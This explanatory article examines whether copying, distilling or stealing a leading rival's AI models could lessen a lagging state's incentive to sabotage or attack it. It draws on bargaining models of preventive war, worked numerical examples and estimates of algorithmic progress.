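# Copying or stealing AI as an alternative to attacking the leader

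## What choice does a state behind in AI face?

A state with weaker artificial intelligence (AI) than a rival can respond by copying or stealing the rival's technology. This matters to international security because a state that fears what the leader will be able to do with its AI in a few years might otherwise sabotage the leader's data centres, or even go to war, while it still can. If it could easily close the gap by learning the leader's methods or taking its models, it would have less to fear and a weaker reason to attack. Nearly everyone who writes about this has the United States and China in mind. The United States leads because American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable systems, while Chinese developers follow some months behind.

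Much of the argument concerns AI more powerful than today's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than AGI.

### The parts of an AI model

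Building a modern AI model takes methods, data and compute. The methods include how to arrange the network, how to clean the data, and which training steps to run and in what order. The data are the text, code, images and worked problems from which the model learns. Compute is computing power, which for the largest models means vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. During training, the chips run the data through the network again and again, and after each pass they adjust the numbers inside it so that its output comes a little closer to what the developers want. Training produces a final set of these numbers, called the model weights. Whoever holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

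AI methods, data and model weights differ a great deal in how easily they cross a border. Researchers publish many methods in papers, and the unpublished ones are in internal documents and employees' heads, where a spy or a rival recruiter can get at them. Anyone can collect public data, and much of the rest is for sale. A paying customer can also get data from the leader's own model by asking it questions and keeping the answers. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers give their weights away (these are "open-weight" models), while the leading American companies guard those of their best systems, though they may not guard them well enough. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judged that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted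 to.

Compute is harder to copy or steal than information, because a state has to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture the chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Copying or stealing information can therefore close only part of the gap with the leader, because a lead in AI also depends on hardware.

### Why a lead can frighten a rival

A power shift is an expected change in what each side could win by fighting, and so in what each can get by bargaining. It can happen without any fighting. If one state's forces, economy and cyber capabilities will be much stronger in five years, its rival can expect worse terms in every dispute from then on. A preventive attack is the use of force now, whether sabotage or war, to stop such a shift. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to strike, whereas a preventive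 attacker may face no immediate danger.

The far end of the scale is what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Wildeford and Delaney define it as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not significantly resist it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the state must be able to keep the position indefinitely. A lead that a rival can close within a year or two, however large, would therefore not count as decisive under their definition, but it could under Wildeford and Delaney's if the leader used it before the rival caught up.

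Whether AI could give any state such a position is very uncertain. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest point out that this requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They worry that a government that believes its survival is at stake may accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent the shift, even if the shift was never technically possible.

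### The options

A state that is behind in AI could attack the leader in many ways. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy review of the debate, ranks what China might do to American AI by severity. The mildest options are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by deniable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. The more severe options are, in ascending order, repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. The mild options may achieve little, because the leader can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere,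 while the severe ones risk nuclear retaliation. Even a conventional missile strike carries that risk, because China apparently has no way to launch one at the American mainland that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

The lagging state can also bargain. It might ask the leader to slow down, to share the technology, or to promise not to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest study promises of this last kind, which they call restraint. Such promises face a commitment problem, because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Penalties that look heavy today, such as a ruined reputation, might mean little to a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Leaders and their aims also change, so a sincere promise by one president is weak evidence about the next. Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, partly because a rival will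 be unsure how large the threat is. They add that a rival which expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until the gap closes. Catching up and bargaining can therefore work together, and a state may well try both.

A third possibility is to accept being behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether states will race to superintelligence or pause, includes an outcome called a "safe loss", in which the rival wins the race and the loser stays safe. The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think this outcome is realistic. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons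 make it quite secure against invasion. Even if a rival built a very good missile defence, a nuclear state could smuggle small devices into the rival's cities in advance.

Fearon's argument is strongest on conquest. It is less reassuring for a government that wants its country to remain a great power. Delaney defines near-total disempowerment as either the Chinese Communist Party having lost power or China no longer counting as a great power. Nuclear weapons protect fairly well against the first, but they would not stop China from declining into a poor, well-armed state that others can largely ignore.

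That leaves catching up, for which there are three routes besides a state's own original research:

- **Public methods.** Developers in the lagging state read what the leader's researchers publish, study open-weight models and hire people who know the techniques.
- **Distillation.** They train their own model on the outputs of the leader's model, so that it learns to imitate answers that were expensive to produce the first time.
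- **Theft.** Spies or hackers take the weights themselves, or the secrets that the leader used to make them.

Copying, theft and attack overlap. A company may distil a rival's model in breach of its terms of service, which falls somewhere between ordinary learning and theft. One reader, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing weights could count as a form of sabotage because it also narrows the gap between the two states. That is right about relative power, but the leader still has its model after a theft, unlike after successful sabotage, and a government deciding how to retaliate is likely to care about that difference.

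### The case for attack

The best-known argument for sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project and do so if necessary. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can safely rush to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

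Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, and rivals could not rely on its assurances that it would not use them. AI projects are also easy targets. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts the dangerous project before it is finished. The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. They also want states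 to spell out in advance how they would escalate, so that a cyberattack serves as a warning and does not start a war by accident.

Governments may not behave like this. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as training a model. But they accept that a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

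Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This implies that a state that can still steal models has an alternative to try before going to war.

### The fast-follower reply

Delaney turns that thought into an objection. The review breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and attaches a credence, or personal degree of belief, to each:

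| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops ASI and nobody else has anything similar | about 70% |
| If China expects that, it will take hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States will back down and not risk a world war | about 60% |

These figures multiply to roughly 25%. The middle figure, which bears on preventive attack, assumes that China already expects to be disempowered, and it counts only attacks that work. A cyberattack that delayed American developers by three weeks would not count. Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 42% chance of a successful delaying attack. All of these figures are one analyst's judgement and are not based on a data set.

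Delaney gives four reasons to doubt that China would attack. The first three are fear of escalation, the lack of any clear line for the United States to cross, and the fact that strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside what states now regard as normal. The fourth is that China may trust its ability to be a fast follower. If AI progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing poorly secured weights even after AI has begun to accelerate its own development, the United States never gains a large enough lead for a decisive strategic advantage, and China has no need to attack.

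The reply arguably applies to more than Delaney uses it for, since it also weakens the first claim in the table. As Delaney says, China would be disempowered by the size of the gap in capabilities, not by an American company reaching a milestone a week earlier. A Chinese government confident of following closely would therefore not expect to face an American monopoly. Its restraint would depend on that confidence, even if the confidence were misplaced. Leaders have to decide whether to attack before they know whether they can catch up, so a mistaken belief that catching up will be easy would restrain them as well as a true one until they discovered the mistake.

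As a counterpoint, Delaney says that China has less compute and might fail to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

Whether copying can replace an attack depends on how quickly the lagging state can catch up, whether catching up restores its power, and how the leader reacts. A delay of a few months may be tolerable when AI improves steadily, but not when it improves explosively. Even with an equal model, the lagging state may have too few chips to use it. The leader can tighten security or punish the lagging state, and it might also use force. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals model weights. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, puts the probability of war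 low in absolute terms, but finds preventive attacks relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Easy copying threatens such a monopoly, so it could alarm the leader even as it reassures the lagging state.

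## Why would cheap catch-up make an attack less attractive?

War destroys wealth and lives, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 40 from war, so any division that gives both more than 40 would leave both better off. A theory of war between rational governments has to explain why they fail to agree on one.

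Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two explanations convincing for why rational governments go to war. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reason to bluff, so one side may demand more than the other will concede. The second is that they may face a commitment problem, because no authority above them can enforce a settlement. Fearon argues that preventive war arises this way. Powell (2006) later argued that the several kinds of commitment problem in Fearon's article share one basic mechanism.

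### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

In Fearon's model, two states divide the same stake again in every period, and one of them is growing stronger. The rising state makes a demand, and the other either accepts it or goes to war, with the winner taking the whole stake from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in every later one. Once it is stronger it will demand a larger share, and its rival will have to accept. No promise can bind it not to, so all it can really offer now is what it can hand over straight away, which is at most the whole stake for one period. The declining state does better to attack if

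δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and the discount factor δ is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one. For a government that cares about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is small, so a large and sudden rise in a rival's strength can justify war even when c is large.

In this argument, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This can happen even if the rising state is not aggressive and neither side misreads the other. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded the United States. By the same reasoning, a Chinese government that was sure it would never be invaded could still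 fear that the United States would one day dictate terms on trade, technology and Taiwan.

A rising state can try to make its promises of restraint more believable. In Patell and Guest's signalling games, a state that expects a decisive advantage signals restraint, and its rival sees the signal and chooses whether to attack before the advantage arrives. The signals differ in when and how they burden the sender, since a promise that sacrifices nothing would not be credible. Fearon mentions a more direct remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. It may gain by doing so if this prevents an attack. He interprets "compensation", the old European practice in which a state that had won territory let its rivals have some too, as an example of this. Copying and theft have a similar effect on the balance of power, but without the leader's consent.

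### How large the shift has to be

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, set the shift directly against the cost of war. One state in their model, the target, may invest in new military capabilities, and the other, the deterrer, may strike before the investment matures. The stake in each period is worth 1. The target would get wT(0) from a war at its present strength and wT(1) once it has the new capabilities, while the deterrer would get wD(0) from a war today. There is no preventive war if

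δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] < 1 − wT(0) − wD(0)

The left-hand side is the discounted effect of the shift. The right-hand side is the cost of war, which is the stake minus what the two sides would get by fighting. A deterrer that fights bears this cost now and keeps its present bargaining position in the next period. If it waits, it avoids the cost but has to concede more later. If the stake is worth 1 and a war would leave each side with 0.4, the cost is 0.2, and the new capabilities would have to raise the target's prospects by slightly more than 0.2 before a strike made sense.

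If the AI leader is the target and the lagging state is the deterrer, anything that shrinks the shift in power favours peace, just as a costlier war does. But in this model the target keeps its new capabilities permanently and the deterrer never acquires any of its own. A lagging state that can copy faces only a temporary disadvantage, and estimating how much that disadvantage matters requires a model in which the technology can spread.

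### What changes when the technology can spread

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, built such a model, with firearms and nuclear weapons in mind. Two states bargain over a continuing flow of benefits. In each period one of them proposes a division, and the other accepts, refuses or goes to war. A war ends the bargaining: the winner takes everything from then on, and both sides bear costs, cA and cB, in every period. After each peaceful period, chance decides whether either state acquires the new technology. If A is the lagging state and B the leader, A's chance of winning a war depends on who has it:

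| Who has the technology | A's chance of winning a war |
|---|---|
| Neither state | p00 |
| Only A | p10 |
| Only B | p01 |
| Both states | p11 |

A does best when it alone has the technology and worst when only B does. The balance between them when both have it can differ from the balance when neither does. For example, a state with superior conventional forces may lose much of that advantage once both sides have nuclear weapons.

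While neither state has the technology, A acquires it with probability λA per period and B with probability λB. Once B has it, A's probability becomes λBA, which is at least as high as λA. Bas and Coe argue that A's chances can rise because A now knows the technology works, which can guide its own efforts, and because A can try to steal it from B. Both reasons clearly apply to AI.

The model is solved backwards from the point where both states have the technology. No further shift is possible then, so there is no war, and at most one adjustment brings the division into line with p11.

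One step earlier, only B has it. With the terms of their condition rearranged, B attacks if

[δ/(1 − δ)] × λBA × [(p11 − p01) − (cA + cB)] > p01 + cB

This produces their best-known finding, that war is more likely when the shift is large, likely and durable. The difference p11 − p01 is the size of the shift, λBA is its likelihood, and δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of all the later periods in which it lasts. However, the attacker in this model is the state that already has the technology and fears losing its monopoly, so a better chance of catching up makes war more likely.

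The lagging state's own motive appears at the earliest stage, when neither side has the technology. What matters then is the expected shift, which averages over the three things that could happen next:

Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00)

Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war if neither side or both sides have the technology, a 0.8 chance if only A has it, and a 0.2 chance if only B does. If neither has it now, and B has a 25% chance of acquiring it in the next period and A a 5% chance, the expected shift in A's chance of winning is −0.06. If both have a 25% chance, the expected shift is zero, however powerful the technology. A attacks when its prospects are so poor that even holding the whole stake until somebody acquires the technology would not make up for them. A also has a stronger motive to attack if it expects a war later anyway, because it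 then gains less from keeping the peace now. In Fearon's model, A has no reason to expect a later war, because power only ever shifts towards one side.

In one of Bas and Coe's numerical cases, state A's position looks much like that of a state far behind in AI. A has a 1% chance per period of getting the technology first, and state B has a 25% chance. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now, would fall to 0.1 if only B had the technology, and would rise to 0.7 once both had it. A attacks immediately, even though catching up would make it stronger than it is today and neither state would start a war once one of them had a monopoly.

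Bas and Coe's historical example of this early danger is the Six-Day War of 1967. Egypt and Israel both had nuclear weapons programmes, and Israel was much closer to success, so the expected shift in power strongly disfavoured Egypt. Bas and Coe draw on historians who argue that Israel attacked first because it feared an Egyptian strike on its nuclear site at Dimona. Other historians dispute this account. The war is also weak evidence of a lagging state's motive to attack, because Israel was ahead and started it. At most, it suggests that Egypt had a strong enough reason to strike for Israel to worry about it.

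In the model, copying weakens the lagging state's motive to attack if it raises λA, the chance of reaching the technology at about the same time as the leader, because the future is then less lopsided. Raising λBA, the chance of catching up afterwards, does not weaken that motive, because while B has a monopoly it can threaten war and immediately demand a larger share as compensation for the advantage it expects to lose. B demands more when A's prospects are better. In Bas and Coe's solution, A's average share is p01 + cB whatever its chance of catching up, as long as that chance is not high enough to break the peace. In the numerical case above, raising λBA from 5% to 6% is enough to make B attack, which gives A still more reason to strike early.

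The claim that easy copying makes an attack less attractive to the lagging state assumes that the leader cannot extract concessions in advance in exchange for letting its rival catch up. This model does not make that assumption, but it is reasonable between nuclear powers, because a threat to go to war over the terms of a settlement would be hard to believe. Sanctions and export controls might still let a leader win some of those concessions.

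### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lagging state currently gets half of what is in dispute (p0 = 0.5). Its rival is about to deploy much more capable AI, after which the lagging state will get a fifth (pL = 0.2) for as long as it is behind. In each quarter of a year, the lagging state has a chance λ of catching up, which would restore the even split. The rival's lead also has a chance h of becoming permanent, which would leave the lagging state with nothing from then on (pD = 0). The lagging state gives the next quarter 98% of the weight of this one (δ = 0.98), a discount rate of about 8% a year.

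Let V be the total value of waiting. It consists of this quarter's share plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, which may be parity for good, nothing for good, or the same position again:

V = pL + δ[λp0/(1 − δ) + h·pD/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ − h)V]

Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the average share per quarter, W:

W = [(1 − δ)pL + δλp0 + δh·pD] / [1 − δ + δ(λ + h)]

An attack that settled the contest at today's even odds would be worth p0 minus the losses from war. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if those losses, averaged over the future in the same way, are below p0 − W. The table gives this threshold as a percentage of the stake.

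| Chance per quarter that the lead becomes permanent | Fast catch-up (λ = 1/3, three quarters on average) | Slow catch-up (λ = 0.02, twelve and a half years on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 34% |

If the lagging state could never catch up but was also never left with nothing, the threshold would be 30%, the difference between its present share and its share while behind. Slow catch-up halves that threshold. Fast catch-up almost removes it, because a state that expects to be level again within a year has little reason to fight.

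A small chance of a permanent lead undoes much of this. If that chance, h, is 5% a quarter, the threshold for the fast follower more than quadruples. The lagging state could now be shut out before it catches up. The probability of that is about 13% for the fast follower, with λ at 1/3, and about 71% for the slow follower. Even 13% matters a great deal because the loss would be permanent. Faster copying cannot fully offset this risk. With h still at 5%, the threshold would be about 3% even if the lagging state had a 95% chance of catching up each quarter.

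The importance of catch-up speed depends on how much the attacker would lose by attacking. A state could lose more in a nuclear war than any figure in the table, in which case the lagging state should wait even if it has no hope of catching up. It might lose less than 1.7% of the stake from a deniable cyberattack, and even a fast follower would then have reason to try one if it expected the attack to work. The speed of catch-up determines whether to attack when the likely losses fall between these extremes, as with a campaign of sabotage that might provoke sanctions or a limited military response.

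### Attacks that only buy time

The example assumes that an attack settles the contest, but an attack on an AI programme would more likely just delay the programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe leave limited strikes out of their model because, they argue, states would launch them for the same reasons as a decisive war. They note, however, that an attacker might have to repeat such strikes.

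Debs and Monteiro work out what repetition does. In a longer version of their game, a strike stops the target from building up its forces for N periods, after which it can try again. The deterrer then has no reason to strike if

δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(N+1))] × [1 − wT(0) − wD(0)]

The shorter the delay, the more often the deterrer has to strike again, and the larger the shift must be to justify striking. Suppose again that a period is a quarter of a year and δ is 0.98. To justify a strike that causes a delay of two quarters, the shift must be about 17 times as large as the one that would justify an otherwise identical strike with a permanent effect. For a delay of five years, it must be about three times as large.

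This should make sabotage less tempting, but a delay is worth more to some states than to others. Suppose that in the worked example an attack preserves the even split for two quarters, and the lagging state keeps its usual chance of mastering the technology in each. If it fails in both, it returns to waiting. With h at 5%, the fast follower should be willing to give up as much as 4.4% of the stake for this delay, and the slow follower only 2.7%. This reverses the earlier order because six months is probably long enough for the fast follower to draw level, while the slow follower will almost certainly still be behind when the leader resumes.

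Cheap copying could therefore make sabotage more attractive, if the sabotage only delays the leader and there is some risk of a permanent lead. The calculation probably overstates the attacker's gain, because a sabotaged leader would be likely to tighten its security and cut off its rival's access to its models, which would lower λ. A government could also both copy and attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI project.

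### Catching up to a weaker position

Matching the leader's AI may not restore the old balance of power if the lagging state is short of chips. Bas and Coe allow for this by keeping p11 separate from p00. In the example, if catching up restores only 40% of the stake instead of 50%, and there is no chance of a permanent lead, the threshold rises from 1.7% to about 11% for the fast follower and from 15% to 20% for the slow follower. Most of the fast follower's remaining motive to attack comes from the tenth of the stake that it will never recover, however fast it copies.

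The lagging state might instead end up better off than before if widely available AI had a levelling effect like that of nuclear weapons, which did more for states with weak conventional forces than for states with strong ones. It would then have even less reason to attack, as long as it believed it would reach that point.

### What the lagging state believes

The government's choice depends on the λ it expects rather than the true λ. Bas and Coe make this point about shifts in power generally. In their model, a state may attack to stop a shift that would never have happened, or wait and be surprised, as the United States was when the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb years earlier than most American estimates. Earlier models treated such shifts as certain and foreseen.

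In the worked example, suppose h is 5% and the losses from war are 15% of the stake. A government that estimates λ at 1/3 waits, because it would accept losses of at most 7.7% to attack. A government that estimates λ at 0.02 attacks, because it would accept up to 34%. The true rate could be the same in both cases. It affects what happens after the decision, when it may be too late to choose differently.

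Uncertainty about λ also strengthens the motive to attack. Suppose the government thinks the two rates are equally likely and must decide now or never. The right threshold is the average of 7.7% and 34%, or about 21%, so attacking would be better than waiting if the losses from war were 15%. Using the average rate, about 0.18, would give a threshold of 13% and wrongly favor waiting. The correct threshold is higher because slow catch-up raises the value of an attack by more than fast catch-up lowers it. A government that could still attack later would have a reason to wait and learn which rate was true, though it would risk the lead becoming permanent in the meantime.

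Theorists disagree about whether secrecy makes an attack more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state sees only an imperfect signal of whether its rival is arming. If arming would cause a large shift in power and the rival has a good chance of escaping detection, the rival sometimes arms in secret and the state sometimes strikes without evidence, even when the rival has not armed. Better intelligence makes war less likely and reduces the share of wars fought by mistake. Bas and Coe argue that concealment can keep the peace. A state that can watch a rival's programme in detail will know when success is imminent, which is when it has most reason to attack. If it can only guess, the danger is spread over many periods and no single moment looks urgent.

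Debs and Monteiro model uncertainty about whether a programme exists, while Bas and Coe model uncertainty about how far a known programme has got. AI looks more like the second case, because everyone knows that American companies are trying to build more powerful AI. That is some reason to expect uncertainty to delay an attack, but not a strong one, because a government that feared a rival might gain a permanent lead without warning could decide that it had no time to watch the rival's progress.

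AI progress is hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that two governments may reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance between them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Delaney thinks even an explosive acceleration would probably be slow enough for China to notice. But noticing what the Americans have built is easier than predicting how it will affect Chinese power, and a government that doesn't foresee that effect has no motive to attack.

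Easy theft of AI will restrain a lagging state from attacking only if its leaders believe that spying would let them catch up. Some analysts think that spying would make any lead in AI short-lived. Rendall and colleagues mention this view but add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

A government also cannot infer λ from the gap it sees today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, distinguishes the calendar lag from the catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A follower six months behind by the calendar might need only three months to reach the leader's present level, since it can learn from what the leader has already done. But because the leader keeps working, the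 follower could copy quickly for years and still be six months behind. Its λ in the worked example would then be zero, and whether it had reason to attack would depend on how much power a six-month lead gives the leader.

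## How do AI methods spread without theft?

A company that has built a leading AI model cannot easily stop others from learning how it did so. Lawful copying makes a given capability cheaper for everyone, but it does not always bring a follower closer to the leader.

### What a follower can learn

Researchers have published some of the most important AI methods of the past decade. In 2017 a Google team described the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which developers can use to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. Anyone can learn further details by inspecting and experimenting on open-weight models, although their developers usually withhold some information, such as the mix of training data.

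In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han measured how much a developer could gain from public knowledge alone. They took one published training recipe and one open dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest compute budget they tried, the newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score on some fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period. A follower could have made these gains without doing any research. The gain for large models may well be bigger, since many of the published changes exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

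Unpublished methods spread through people. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that staff changing employers had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, adds gossip between researchers. An engineer can lawfully take general skills to a new job, but not the old employer's documents. Methods probably spread more easily this way between American companies than between the United States and China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

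A follower also saves effort by knowing that a result is possible, because it doesn't have to spend years on approaches that might all fail. Bas and Coe gave this as one reason to expect a state to catch up more easily once its rival has a technology. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information available. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other developers had built their own reasoning models within months. Some used several times less compute, though distillation may explain part of that saving.

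Copying still takes time and money. A follower has to work out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need to do research despite what they learn from others.

### How fast the cost falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a model that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

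For some years the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is an improvement of nearly three times a year. Later estimates vary widely:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and got a central estimate of six times a year. Their results ranged from no improvement at all to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to calibrate the effect of compute.
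- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between two and fifty. This includes the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, which most earlier work left out.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates in October 2026. They covered both training models and running them, and the result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

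The best current estimate is therefore between 2.5 and ten times a year. A more exact estimate is hard to make because the leading companies no longer reveal how much compute they use.

Suppose the leader spent $100 million on compute to train a model. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so the follower gains from cheaper chips as well as from better methods. The cost of training an equally capable model would fall like this:

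| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost one year later | Cost two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $28 million | $8 million |
| 6 times | $12 million | $1.4 million |
| 10 times | $7 million | $0.5 million |

These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. They also assume that the follower gets every improvement as soon as anyone does. The 2024 study similarly treated all developers as equally good at any given date. Epoch AI accepts that this is false and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. These estimates measure the progress of the whole field, and a particular follower could be well behind it.

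### Why a follower can stay behind

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training a program to recognise the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train a more capable model on the same budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

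The leader benefits from the performance effect too, and with the largest budget it will usually reach new capabilities first. Suppose the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, both increase their compute k times a year, and both become g times as efficient each year. If capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, the follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, where

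(gk)^L = r, so L = ln r / ln(gk)

A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With r = 10 and k = 5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind if efficiency improves 2.5 times a year and seven months behind if it improves tenfold. The lag stays the same from year to year, however cheap old capabilities become. If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, which Pilz and colleagues thought had happened, r rises and the lag lengthens.

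Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, shows both effects. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model that Google released in April 2026, scored 142.4. By then the best model scored 158.6.

A constant lag need not give the lagging state a reason to attack. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), argues that a state that is permanently behind has little to gain from attacking if AI improves gradually as resources grow, but a much stronger motive if AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage.

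The importance of a lead also depends on what the AI is for. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so leaders had little left to gain and others could catch up. In high-speed trading, by contrast, a slightly better system can take most of the profit. Cyberwarfare is probably closer to trading, so a lag of several months could be a serious disadvantage even if the follower's AI were very good.

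### Methods that work best at large scale

The formula for L assumes that a new method helps large and small developers equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it often does not. They tried to explain the 2024 study's estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. With all of them in place, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the Transformer. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

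They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from about eightfold when the target was easy to 29-fold when it was harder. If this trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers would give a 352-fold gain. With the Chinchilla rule and some smaller improvements, the total gain would be about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with a very small budget, the decade of progress might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period.

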